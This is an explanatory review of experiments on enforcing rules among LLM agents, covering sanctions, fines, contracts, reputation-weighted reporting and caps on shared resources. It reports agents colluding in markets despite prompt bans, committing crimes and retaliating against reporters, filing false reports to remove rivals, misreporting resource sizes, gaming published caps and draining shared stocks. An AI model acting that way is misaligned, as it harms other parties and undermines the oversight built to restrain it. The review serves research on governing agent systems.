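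A shop could have the same problem if it limits refunds but its agent can also issue vouchers. With 20 refunds of up to $100 and 20 vouchers of up to $250 an hour, the agent can cost the shop

20 × $100 + 20 × $250 = $7,000 an hour,

not $2,000. One budget in dollars for both tools would hold the loss to $2,000 whichever the agent used, provided the shop remembered every tool that can give money away.

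### Refusal against punishment

In Study 2, Hyland-Wood and colleagues made crime more rewarding by giving agents 80 points of Influence, a score that raises their pay, for punching or intimidating someone. They also introduced sanctions. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and a proven report led to an immediate penalty.

Under witness proof, the software accepted an accurate report at the rate that police in New South Wales take legal action over that kind of crime (49% for intimidation, for example). Under record proof, it looked up the crime in the signed record, so every accurate report succeeded. The researchers ran each version five times.

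| Rule | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions with witness proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions with record proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Crime tools refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, committed about nine in ten of the crimes. Its profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentions "physical confrontations". Anchor also made 36 of the 37 attempts that the software blocked.

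The totals suggest that punishment increased crime, but they are too noisy to establish that. Under record proof, runs with identical rules had between 2 and 123 crimes. Sanctions were also rare, because few victims walked to the police station. Victims or witnesses reported 16% of crimes under witness proof and 4% under record proof.

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes under both kinds of sanction than with no enforcement, although total crimes were higher under sanctions. The counts for these nine are small. Perhaps the threat of punishment deterred most of the agents but not the one whose instructions favoured conflict.

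Punishment also put agents who reported crimes at risk. After proven reports, offenders committed 28 crimes against reporters under witness proof and 33 under record proof. Denying agents the crime tools avoids this danger because nobody has to report anything.

### Why crime still paid

Study 3 gave sanctions a fairer test by letting agents report crimes from anywhere. The researchers again ran each version five times, now for two simulated days. Agents reported about a third of crimes, and 42% of reports led to a sanction with witness proof, compared with 92% with record proof. The other 8% of reports with record proof matched no crime.

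Agents committed fewer offences when proof was better (118, compared with 154), and the total was lower in four of the five matched pairs of runs. Anchor's offences fell from 126 to 107 and everyone else's from 28 to 11. However, agents under record proof also read in their prompts that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read only that it might be. That statement alone could have caused the difference.

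Agents reoffended after 49 of the 57 sanctions. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time remained to reoffend. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, the shortest gap between turns.

A calculation by Hyland-Wood and colleagues makes this less surprising. An act of intimidation earned 80 Influence and a proven report cost 210. If agents report 33% of crimes, the expected penalty is

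record proof: 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69

witness proof: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34.

Both are below 80, so an agent that cared only about Influence would have kept intimidating people. Intimidation would have stopped producing a net gain in Influence if agents had reported 38% of crimes under record proof or 78% under witness proof, or if the penalty had risen from 210 to about 242 under record proof or 499 under witness proof.

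Even Anchor gained more from its crimes than it lost. It received 54 sanctions for 233 crimes, about one for every four. If all of these crimes were intimidation, by far the most common offence, each earned Anchor 80 Influence and lost it about 49 on average. The experiment therefore never imposed a penalty that should have deterred a calculating offender, and Becker's model predicts the quick relapse.

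Anchor probably wasn't weighing gains against penalties, though, because its written reasoning treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. In six additional runs in Study 2, Influence had no effect, which should have made crime less attractive, but crime fell in three runs and rose in three compared with matching runs. A larger penalty, which nobody has tried, might also have failed.

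### How much the town can show

The study is a narrow test of punishment because every agent ran on the same model, each version had only three to five runs, and most of the evidence concerns one character whose instructions rewarded conflict. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that deterrence may work better where many agents commit crimes. They also designed the system that signs the records and refuses the calls, so they have an interest in the result. But they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which makes selective reporting unlikely.

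Refusal was also easier in the town because its crimes were separate tools that no honest agent needed. Blocking them hardly restricted honest agents, though the researchers didn't measure what such a rule might prevent those agents from doing. At the shop, by contrast, false and genuine refunds go through the same tool, so blocking it would stop both. Agents in the town could still insult or mislead each other with permitted messages, and the study didn't count those harms.

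### Fines in a market with two firms

Penalties had a much clearer effect in the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated. Two agents ran rival firms that could each make two products. In every round they chose how much of each to produce, and prices fell as total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The firms could raise their profits at customers' expense by each concentrating on a different product. The agents could not talk to each other, but each could see what the other had produced.

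The researchers compared three versions of this market, running each one 90 times. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and dividing the market. In the third, software checked the public production figures for signs of collusion and issued a warning, then fines, then a suspension. Fines rose from 35% to 75% to 100% of a round's profit as violations continued, with a minimum of $200.

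| Version | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 3.0 | 44% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The improvement appeared in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written prohibition was unreliable, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it.

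The fines may not explain all of the improvement, because firms in the third version also received a notice every round with their current status, their progress towards a clean record and advice to diversify their production. The advice partly repeated the prompt's ban on specialising, but the running feedback was new. No version provided the feedback without the fines.

Not every firm responded to the fines, and the software issued 427 of them across the 90 runs. One GPT-5 Mini firm, for example, still faced a penalty rate of 100% in round 25 and had not yet completed a clean round. The software also checked for the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so agents could have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Average profits fell by 16%, but an unknown part of that drop came from the fines themselves.

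### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties that the agents designed themselves. It used four social dilemmas, games where each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other does.

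A contract can reverse this. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator transfers 2 points to that player. A lone defector then ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points it would get by cooperating. A lone cooperator ends up with 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point it would get by defecting. In Becker's terms, the probability of punishment is 1 and the sanction is twice the gain.

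A mediator achieves the same result without a payment. Each player can let the mediator choose for them, and it cooperates if both players delegate but defects if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each. A player who tries to exploit the other by not delegating gets at most 1, because the mediator defects.

Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points and matched them in every combination, three times each. Under the contract and mediator rules, the agents proposed designs and voted on which to use. The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

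| Rule | Average score | Score after users switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single game, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with past behaviour visible | 0.23–0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models mostly cited self-interest to explain their choices, so the contracts could work without making them kinder. But the models had to understand the offer, and GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator, partly because it often failed to delegate when that was in its interest. The games were also unusually favourable to contracts, because each had a handful of possible actions and the software collected every payment.

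### When enforcement costs the victim

Contracts did much worse in a busier market. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, put 18 agents in a marketplace for 200 rounds. Every agent ran on DeepSeek-V3 and was told to maximise its own utility, a score for how well it did. Each could make one of three goods, losing 1 point for every unit it made. It gained 3 points for every unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to trade. But an agent could also accept someone's goods and deliver nothing in return.

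From round 51, the researchers added hostile agents that always cheated. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents were hostile. The totals below cover only the honest agents.

| Rule added to ordinary trading | Utility per honest agent |
| --- | --- |
| Mediator that exchanges both sides' goods | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links with cheats | 1,352 |
| Automatic escalating fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
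| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that charges for complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

The mediator worked because neither side could cheat once both had delegated the trade to it. Agents used the mediator, which was free, for 58% of trades. Contracts required a proposal, a review and a signature for each deal, and agents completed only 2,717 trades under them, compared with 12,563 under ordinary trading. In *CoopEval*, a contract covered one simple game, so these extra steps hardly mattered.

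A victim had to spend 1 unit of utility to bring a complaint to the court, and more if the complaint failed. Under the last rule in the table, an agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Ng and Shen argue that self-interested agents left complaining and punishing to others to avoid spending their own utility. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had used the court or punished anyone, honest agents should have done about as well as under ordinary trading. But in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agents arrived, they scored only 206 under the court and 189 under paid punishment, compared with 318 under ordinary trading.

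Some of these gaps may be chance, because the researchers ran each rule only once. When they later replaced the simple cheats with LLM agents told to sabotage the mediated market, one version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%, while the strongest attack lowered it by 13%. The 7% advantage of automatic fines over ordinary trading is smaller than either of these changes, so it is weak evidence that fines helped. The mediator's 29% advantage is more convincing, especially because it grew as more cheats joined.

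Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, a contributor got back 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 of each token it put in, but everyone did better if all contributed than if no one did.

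Before contributing, each agent joined either a group without sanctions or one where members could reward and punish each other. Each token an agent spent on punishment took three tokens from the target. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

| Model | Rounds in the sanctioning group | Average contribution out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
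| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two of them often avoided the sanctioning group, and o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. By contrast, o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the group but contributed only about half its tokens. These models date from early 2025 or before, and o1-preview had only one run.

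The LLM agents also preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one punished more often than they rewarded. An institution that relies on its members to punish each other may therefore work differently when they are AI agents.

### False reports and the removal of bad agents

Another weakness of rules that rely on reports is that an agent can use them against its competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. In each simulation, half the agents were good and half were bad. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that was removed stopped earning rewards.

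The researchers created some of the bad agents by training a model on unrelated material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code. They did not train these agents to misuse the reporting system, but the agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations. When every report led to immediate removal, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable remedy gives each agent a reputation as a reporter,

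*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is its number of confirmed reports, *f* its number of false ones and *k* the severity of the penalty. A small model checks an accusation only when the reputations of the agents making it add up to at least 2/3. With *k* = 3, a new agent starts at 2/3 and can trigger a check alone. One false report lowers its reputation to 1/3 and another to 1/6, so it would then take four such agents to trigger a check. Each further false report costs more, which stops an agent from protecting its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones.

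The researchers scored each system on how well it removed bad agents without removing good ones, where a score of 1 was no better than chance. In the marketing simulation with specially trained bad agents, immediate removal scored 1.33, checking every report scored 1.89 and escalating reputation penalties scored 2.76. The reputation system came first or second in 11 of 12 settings.

A simpler rule removed any agent whose report failed the check. It worked very well against agents explicitly told to abuse reporting, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot simulation. But against the specially trained agents in that simulation, it scored 0.72, worse than chance, because it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

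These results show that a group can identify and remove bad agents, but not that a penalty makes a bad agent behave better, because a removed agent has no later behaviour to measure. Removal could have stopped Anchor even though sanctions didn't.

### Why the results differ

The agents' instructions explain much of the disagreement. Firms in the Cournot market were instructed to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. The *CoopEval* agents were pursuing points, and breaching a contract lost them points. Anchor's profile called for conflict, but its punishment was a loss of Influence. The *g* and *S* in Becker's condition have to measure what the agent is pursuing. If a report leads to more conflict, the sanction could even be a reward for an agent that pursues conflict.

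The kind of sanction also mattered. Software automatically detected and fined suspected collusion, and the fine could take a firm's whole profit for the round. In the town, someone had to report the crime, and the average penalty was smaller than the gain. In the 18-agent marketplace and the public-goods game, agents had to pay to punish. Having to report a violation or pay to punish it gives agents a reason to let it pass.

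A sanction may also have to change an LLM agent's prompt to change its behaviour, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest. The Cournot firms read about their penalties before every decision, which is consistent with this idea, but no experiment has tested this effect separately.

Differences between tasks and models make it hard to draw firmer conclusions. The best move is easier to work out in a two-player game than in a town with 39 tools, and models varied widely even within the same experiment. A useful next test would run the town with several models, without Anchor's profile, and with a penalty large enough to make crime unprofitable.

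Marketplace operators that rely on penalties usually can't read the trading agents' prompts, so for now they have to guess whether a $500 fine would be a serious loss to those agents or mean nothing to them.

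## Can access limits stop agents from exhausting a shared resource?

Access limits can stop agents from exhausting a shared resource if the limits cap total use, tighten when the resource shrinks, and apply to everyone who can reach it. Capping each agent separately is often not enough, because the agents can exhaust the resource together even if each one stays within its own cap.

Reid and colleagues describe an organisation whose agents share a pool of API credits that refills every day. Suppose the organisation buys 1,000 credits a day from a translation service, and five agents each use 20 credits an hour. The pool is empty after ten hours, and all five agents stall until the next refill. No agent behaved unreasonably, but a credit spent on a better translation helps the agent that spends it, while the shortage falls mostly on the other four.

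Economists call a shared resource a common-pool resource when it is hard to keep users out and each user's consumption leaves less for the rest. Over-extraction means taking from it faster than it refills. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) describes the tools, computing power and databases that agents share as "artificial commons", where agents that are each well aligned can still do damage together. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of over-extraction, in which programs collecting training data for language models downloaded so much from small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

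### How a renewable stock runs out

The translation credits come back at midnight however wasteful the agents were. A renewable stock, such as the fish in a lake, is less forgiving, because the amount that grows back depends on the amount left. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simple stock of this kind into GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds at most 100 units. If it contains *S*ₜ units at the start of round *t* and the agents together harvest *H*ₜ, the rest doubles, up to the lake's capacity:

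*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(100, 2(*S*ₜ − *H*ₜ)).

Five agents that take 10 units each leave 50, which doubles to 100, so they can continue for ever. Small increases break the cycle.

| Harvest per round | Stock at the start of each round |
| --- | --- |
| Five agents take 10 each | 100, 100, 100, … |
| Four take 10 and one takes 12 | 100, 96, 88, 72, 40, then nothing |
| Five take 12 each | 100, 80, 40, then nothing |
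| Six take 10 each | 100, 80, 40, then nothing |

The decline speeds up because each shortfall doubles. If the stock is *D* units below capacity and the agents take *x* units more than 50, the next shortfall is 2*D* + 2*x*. A repeated excess of 2 units produces shortfalls of 4, 12, 28 and 60. An agent that checks only the current level has little reason for concern early on, when the stock is still at 96.

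A selfish agent also has a reason to continue. If the lake starts full and the total harvest is 50, taking one extra unit leaves 2 fewer units in the next round. If the five agents share that loss equally, the agent that took the extra unit gains 1 and loses 0.4, while the other four lose 1.6 between them. The agent loses less in a larger group, because its share of the loss is 2/*n* for *n* agents. With 64 agents, it loses about 0.03.

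In the last row of the table, all six agents obey a limit of 10 units each, and the lake still empties in three rounds. A per-agent cap protects the stock only if someone also controls how many agents may join. Limiting their number is harder with software than with fishing boats, because copying an agent takes seconds.

A safe cap can also become unsafe if the stock shrinks. Suppose pollution kills some of the fish and the stock drops to 60. If the agents go on taking 50, they leave 10, which doubles to 20, and the next harvest takes everything. If they take only the part of the stock above 50, they harvest 10 and leave 50, which doubles back to 100 in one round.

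The same rule, leaving 50 units in the lake, also protects the stock if the manager overestimates growth. Suppose the remaining fish multiply by 1.8 each round instead of 2. A fixed harvest of 50 takes the stock from 100 to 90, 72 and 39.6, and then to zero. If the agents always leave 50 units, the stock settles at 90 and they harvest 40 a round, which is less than the manager had planned.

### Caps, shares and prices

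A manager can limit the harvest by capping the total, setting a quota for each agent, adjusting the cap as the stock changes, or charging for each unit harvested.

| Limit | If a sixth agent joins | If the stock falls to 60 | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total of 50 a round | The total stays at 50 | The stock runs out | Agents race to take their part first |
| Quota of 10 for each agent | The total rises to 60 and the stock runs out | The stock runs out | The manager must control entry |
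| Equal shares of whatever exceeds 50 | Each share falls from 10 to 8.3 | Each of five agents gets 2, and the stock recovers | Someone must measure the stock honestly |
| Price per unit | The harvest rises unless the price does | The stock runs out unless the price rises sharply | The manager may misjudge demand |

A total cap protects a stable stock but gives each user a reason to hurry. Once the group has taken 50 units, the round is over, so a slow agent may get nothing. Fishing fleets have responded to such caps by buying faster boats and catching the whole allowance in a short season. Agents would probably race too. If the shop's translation credits refill at midnight, an agent doing non-urgent work at 12:01 may use up the credits before another agent needs them for an urgent customer at noon.

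Many fisheries have therefore divided the total into individual shares, often called catch shares. A boat that owns 2% of the catch can take its fish whenever it likes, and its allowance shrinks automatically when the regulator lowers the total. *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, a 2017 paper by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, compared 39 US fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that hadn't, and found that seasons became longer on average.

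Catch shares may also help prevent fisheries from collapsing. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined records of 11,135 fisheries and found that, by 2003, those with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. However, only 121 fisheries had catch shares, and governments had not chosen those fisheries at random. Catch shares also usually come with a firm limit on the total catch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dividing the catch from the effect of capping it.

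Equal shares don't account for differences in need. The shop's refund agent might need 400 translation credits on a day when the purchasing agent needs 20. Letting agents trade their shares would help, as would keeping a small reserve for urgent work. Letting a model decide the split may not help. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) had single models divide one budget among several problems, and under moderate pressure an equal split did better than the splits chosen by three of the six models. Some of their failures came from making partial progress on a problem they could solve and then giving up.

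A price lets each agent decide how much to take. Suppose each of the five agents wants 20 − *p* units when a unit costs *p*. At a price of 10, they take 10 units each and the lake is safe. If the manager has underestimated demand and each agent wants 22 − *p*, they take 12 each and empty the lake in three rounds, unless the manager notices and raises the price. Under a total cap, the same mistake would leave some agents with less than they want but wouldn't harm the lake.

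The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each approach is better in his 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*. Let *v* be how quickly the value of another unit to the users falls as they take more, and *h* how quickly the harm from another unit rises. If *σ*² is the variance in the manager's estimate of what units are worth to users, the average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

*σ*²(*v* − *h*) / 2*v*².

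When harm rises steeply, *h* exceeds *v* and the fixed quantity is better. The lake is an extreme case, because harvests up to 50 do no lasting damage and anything above 50 starts a decline. A server that slows gradually under load is closer to the opposite case, so a price might suit it well. If the manager knows exactly what users want, *σ*² is zero and the two approaches give the same result.

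Prices also share a weakness with fines, because they restrain an agent only if it or its owner minds paying.

### Imposed limits and users' own rules

Elinor Ostrom, whose work inspired Johnson's graduated sanctions, collected cases of people sharing a resource without ruining it. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* examines mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some of which had lasted for centuries. These cases are counterexamples to the idea, made famous by Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, that people who share a resource will ruin it.

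The successful groups had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource and how much of it there was. Monitors who answered to the users, or were users themselves, checked what people took. Sanctions were graduated, so a first offence might bring only a small fine. Users could also take part in changing the rules, which helped the rules fit local conditions.

Several of these features have obvious equivalents in software. A list of valid credentials can define who may draw on a credit pool, a meter can record each agent's use, and an operator can throttle an agent before suspending it. Reid and colleagues suggest controlling extraction through pricing, quotas or rationing, with circuit breakers on total use.

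But Ostrom also warned about limits imposed from outside. When governments in countries such as Nepal and Niger took over village forests, she wrote, the villages' own restrictions lost their authority, and the governments had too few officials to enforce new ones. Forests that had been restricted became open to almost anyone. In 2000, Juan-Camilo Cárdenas and two colleagues reported a related result from rural Colombia in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*. In a game about using a forest, villagers who could discuss their choices did better than villagers under a weakly enforced outside rule, who became more selfish.

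Weak enforcement is less of a problem for a credit pool, because software can check every request. A more serious problem is that whoever sets the quotas may not know that the refund agent is about to face 300 complaints about broken lamps, while the agents and the employees who use them might. A sensible compromise would be to enforce the total from outside and let the pool's users decide how to divide it.

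### How agents behave without a limit

GovSim tests whether agents restrain themselves when they share a resource. Each simulated month, five copies of a model privately choose how much to harvest, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. A run succeeds if the resource lasts twelve months, but nothing stops the agents from taking all of it in the first month.

Of the 13 models in Piatti and colleagues' main 2024 results, eight exhausted the shared resource in all 15 of their runs, usually within a simulated month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource in eight runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in seven. When the researchers added a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents that had had time to settle on a norm, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

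Poor reasoning seems to have caused many of these failures. When asked to choose a harvest alone, models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Survival increased by four months on average when the agents' memory included a sentence stating how much the group could take without shrinking the stock. Agents also overused the resource more when the researchers stopped them from talking to each other.

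Newer models look much better in some simulations. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four equal agents share a pool of $120 that regrew like the lake. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and two other models each preserved the pool in all five of their runs, and o4-mini did so in two of five. GPT-4o is an older model, so better models can't be the whole explanation.

The payoffs for Borah's agents probably made restraint easier than in GovSim, where an agent earns only what it harvests. Borah's agents earned a point for every $3 they took and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. An agent that took another $3 therefore gained 1 point and lost 0.75, a net gain of only a quarter of a point in that round.

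Willis and colleagues tested larger groups, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies under selfish or cooperative instructions and turned them into short programs. In each round of the common-pool game, a program could limit its extraction or extract intensively. If every program extracted intensively in the same round, they would destroy a full stock. The researchers then simulated users who copied the models and instructions that earned the most.

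In groups of four, the agents eventually achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, they achieved 15%, and about four-fifths of the users had chosen selfish instructions. This fits the lake example, where an agent in a large group suffers almost none of the harm from its own overuse. It also supports Reid and colleagues' argument that organisations whose agents hold back will lose out to those whose agents don't. The percentages aren't a forecast, because the programs couldn't communicate or recognise each other, and real users don't choose assistants only by their earnings.

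### The energy reserve

Models can also exhaust a resource that they will need later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four households with solar power, each run by a copy of the same model. Each household had 7.25 kWh of surplus energy during the day and needed 10 kWh at night. It could store its surplus, give some to a shared reserve, reduce its use, or draw on the reserve. Each agent was prompted to keep its own electricity running and told that heavy use of the reserve could leave less for everyone later. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the only limit on how much each could draw was its own remaining need.

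After using its own surplus, each of the four households was 2.75 kWh short a night, or 11 kWh in total. The researchers changed only how quickly the reserve renewed. The agents kept it near or above its most productive level when it could replace up to 13.75 or 11 kWh a day, but began to drain it when it could replace at most 10 kWh.

At a maximum of 9.17 kWh, the reserve ended up effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. Most of the cost came in the second half of the run, when the households had to buy electricity from the grid. More reasoning effort substantially reduced the damage for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but not for GPT-5.4 Mini or Grok 4.3.

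The agents could have avoided this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for the whole group would have kept the reserve productive. Simulated households that cared only about themselves also kept it productive when they gave enough weight to the future. When they gave future service less weight, they drained the reserve much as the models had. The models may have been short-sighted, or they may have failed to coordinate or to understand how the reserve renewed itself, but the study can't show which.

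The study didn't test a cap, but judging by its figures, one would have required only a small sacrifice. The reserve started at 30 kWh, half its capacity, where it renews fastest. Limiting each household to a quarter of 9.17 kWh, or about 2.29 kWh a night, would have kept it at that level, ignoring wear on the battery. Each household would have had to find or do without another 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its night-time demand. As with the lake, the cap would have to be tighter if the reserve fell below 30 kWh, because renewal would slow.

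### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make binding rules, much as Ostrom's successful villages did. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share the same lake for twelve rounds. After each harvest, they can propose laws as short Python programs. Software tests every proposal on a copy of the lake, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in later rounds. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

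Each agent needs 7 units a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. A full lake can sustain a harvest of 50 units, more than the 35 the group needs. Across 40 runs with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, every agent survived to the end 52.5% of the time when agents could only talk, and 75% of the time when they could make laws. Because Rehm made six comparisons, the difference could still be due to chance.

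Laws helped much less when the lake shrank. In the harshest version, its capacity fell to 56 units, which allows a sustainable harvest of 28. That is exactly enough for four agents, but the group had five, who need 35. The group could survive by expelling a member in time or by living partly on savings. It avoided starvation in one of 40 runs with laws and in none without them.

The agents often proposed expulsion, but when the test run showed voters whom a law would remove, only 1.6% of those laws passed. Voters were more willing to approve an expulsion that would happen later. Rehm tested one law in two versions, one that removed someone immediately and one that did so in a future round. The law won 8% of votes when the test run named the victim and 55% when the removal was delayed, even though most voters on the delayed version wrote that it would remove someone.

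Survival rose to 27.5% when the group started with a treasury of 100 units. In 10 of the 11 successful runs, the agents used the treasury to keep all five members. Letting the models reason longer produced the same success rate, but every group that survived did so by shrinking.

In this version of the lake, a cap of 28 would save the fish, but someone would still have to decide which agent goes without. The shop's problem is usually milder because it can pause a low-priority agent until the next day or buy more credits. It should make that choice before the pool runs low, because agents voting on their own removal may take too long or choose badly.

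GovSim-SelfGovern enforced the laws that agents passed, including catch caps, which made up almost half of all proposals. But the agents chose whether to have a cap and how strict to make it. The software also rejected caps that would force an agent into poverty, which ruled out some of the strictest conservation measures. The study therefore measures how well agents govern themselves and can't show what a well-chosen cap imposed from outside would do.

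### Experiments with enforced caps

Borah's simulation enforces a cap of $30 a round on each of its four equal agents, but the cap is loose. The sustainable total is $60, and four agents at the cap would empty the $120 pool in one round, so their success depended on taking less than the cap allowed.

In two other versions, three agents choose first, and a fourth sees what they took before choosing. The fourth agent is either a "boss", who can take at most $30, or a "king", who can take everything that remains. On average, the six models in the main results preserved the pool in 90% of runs among equals, 47% with a boss and 23% with a king. GPT-5 succeeded in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king. Even a loose cap on the most powerful agent may therefore help a great deal, although the change of title from boss to king could account for part of the difference.

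When Borah also let the king announce the size of the pool before the others chose, the average success rate fell to 13%. A cap that depends on the size of the pool has the same vulnerability if it relies on the agents' own reports.

The POLIS programme tested an enforced cap more directly. In Abdullah X's resource experiment, four agents share 100 units of computing capacity for a single round. Each agent sees how much all four tasks need and submits one request. If the requests total more than 100 units, software reduces them all by the same proportion.

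This way of sharing rewards exaggeration. If four agents need 30 units each and request 30, each receives 25. If one requests 60 instead, the total is 150 and that agent gets 40, while the others get 20 each. A cap of 30 on each request removes the advantage. Four capped requests can still add up to 120, which is more than the 100 units available, so the proportional reduction is still necessary.

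Abdullah X applied the same cap of 30 once with the number hidden from the agents and once with it visible. Among agents that needed less than 30, revealing the cap increased requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when agents were pursuing their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 when they were pursuing the group's. Telling agents to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed reduced both figures to zero.

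The effect is small, but it shows that a published limit can become a target. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds that trigger circuit breakers, so that agents can't game them. Hiding an ordinary quota is less attractive, because an honest agent can't plan its work without knowing its quota. It seems better to tell agents the quota and ask them to request only what they need.

An exploratory comparison included congestion pricing, which makes capacity more expensive when demand is high. The results below are for GPT-4.1 Mini when it was told to maximise the whole group's welfare.

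| Rule | Efficiency (1 is best) | Overclaiming (0 is none) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Visible cap of 30 | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap and a request to take only what is needed | 0.930 | 0 |
| Hidden cap of 30 | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

Pricing came first by a narrow margin, but Abdullah X chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only a reason to run a proper test. The figure for no cap is more surprising, because the same model scored 0.997 without a cap and never overclaimed when it pursued its own payoff. Some agents told to help the group had reasoned that they should request capacity for everyone's tasks, and several did so at once. Agents that mean to help the group can therefore over-extract if they don't coordinate.

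The experiment lasted one round and the capacity didn't regrow, so it tests how caps divide a fixed amount, not whether they preserve a stock over time.

### When a cap causes a stampede

A shared service can also fail when agents all use it at the same time, even if it has enough capacity for all of them. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 Claude Code agents that shared one API key. Three crashed after the API dropped their connections or returned errors, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers say that the API could have served all 11 one after another, and that starting them five seconds apart would have been enough to avoid the crashes.

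They then tested different controls on a simulated API with 11 scripted agents. Without coordination, 73% of the agents failed. A limit on simultaneous requests didn't help on its own, and 82% failed. The full system also tracked the provider's rate limits, slowed down when errors increased, and retried failed requests from one central place. With it, 0% to 18% of agents failed, depending on the run. Switching off only the central retries raised the failure rate to 64%.

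If each agent retries on its own, they may all retry at the same moment and overload the service again. The percentages probably don't carry over to real systems, because the scripted agents gave up after one serious error, which a real agent might survive. But a manager who caps a shared resource still has to decide what happens to refused requests. A central queue with a place for each agent is safer than an error message that leads them all to retry.

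None of these experiments enforced a sustainable total cap on language-model agents harvesting a stock that regrows. We can tell without an experiment that the lake would survive under such a cap. If software releases only the amount above 50 units, agents can't push the stock below 50, however greedy they are or whatever they agree among themselves. An experiment could show how much useful work the agents would get done with the amount they were allowed, and whether they would exaggerate their needs or register more agents in response.

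## Who can enforce limits when agents have different owners?

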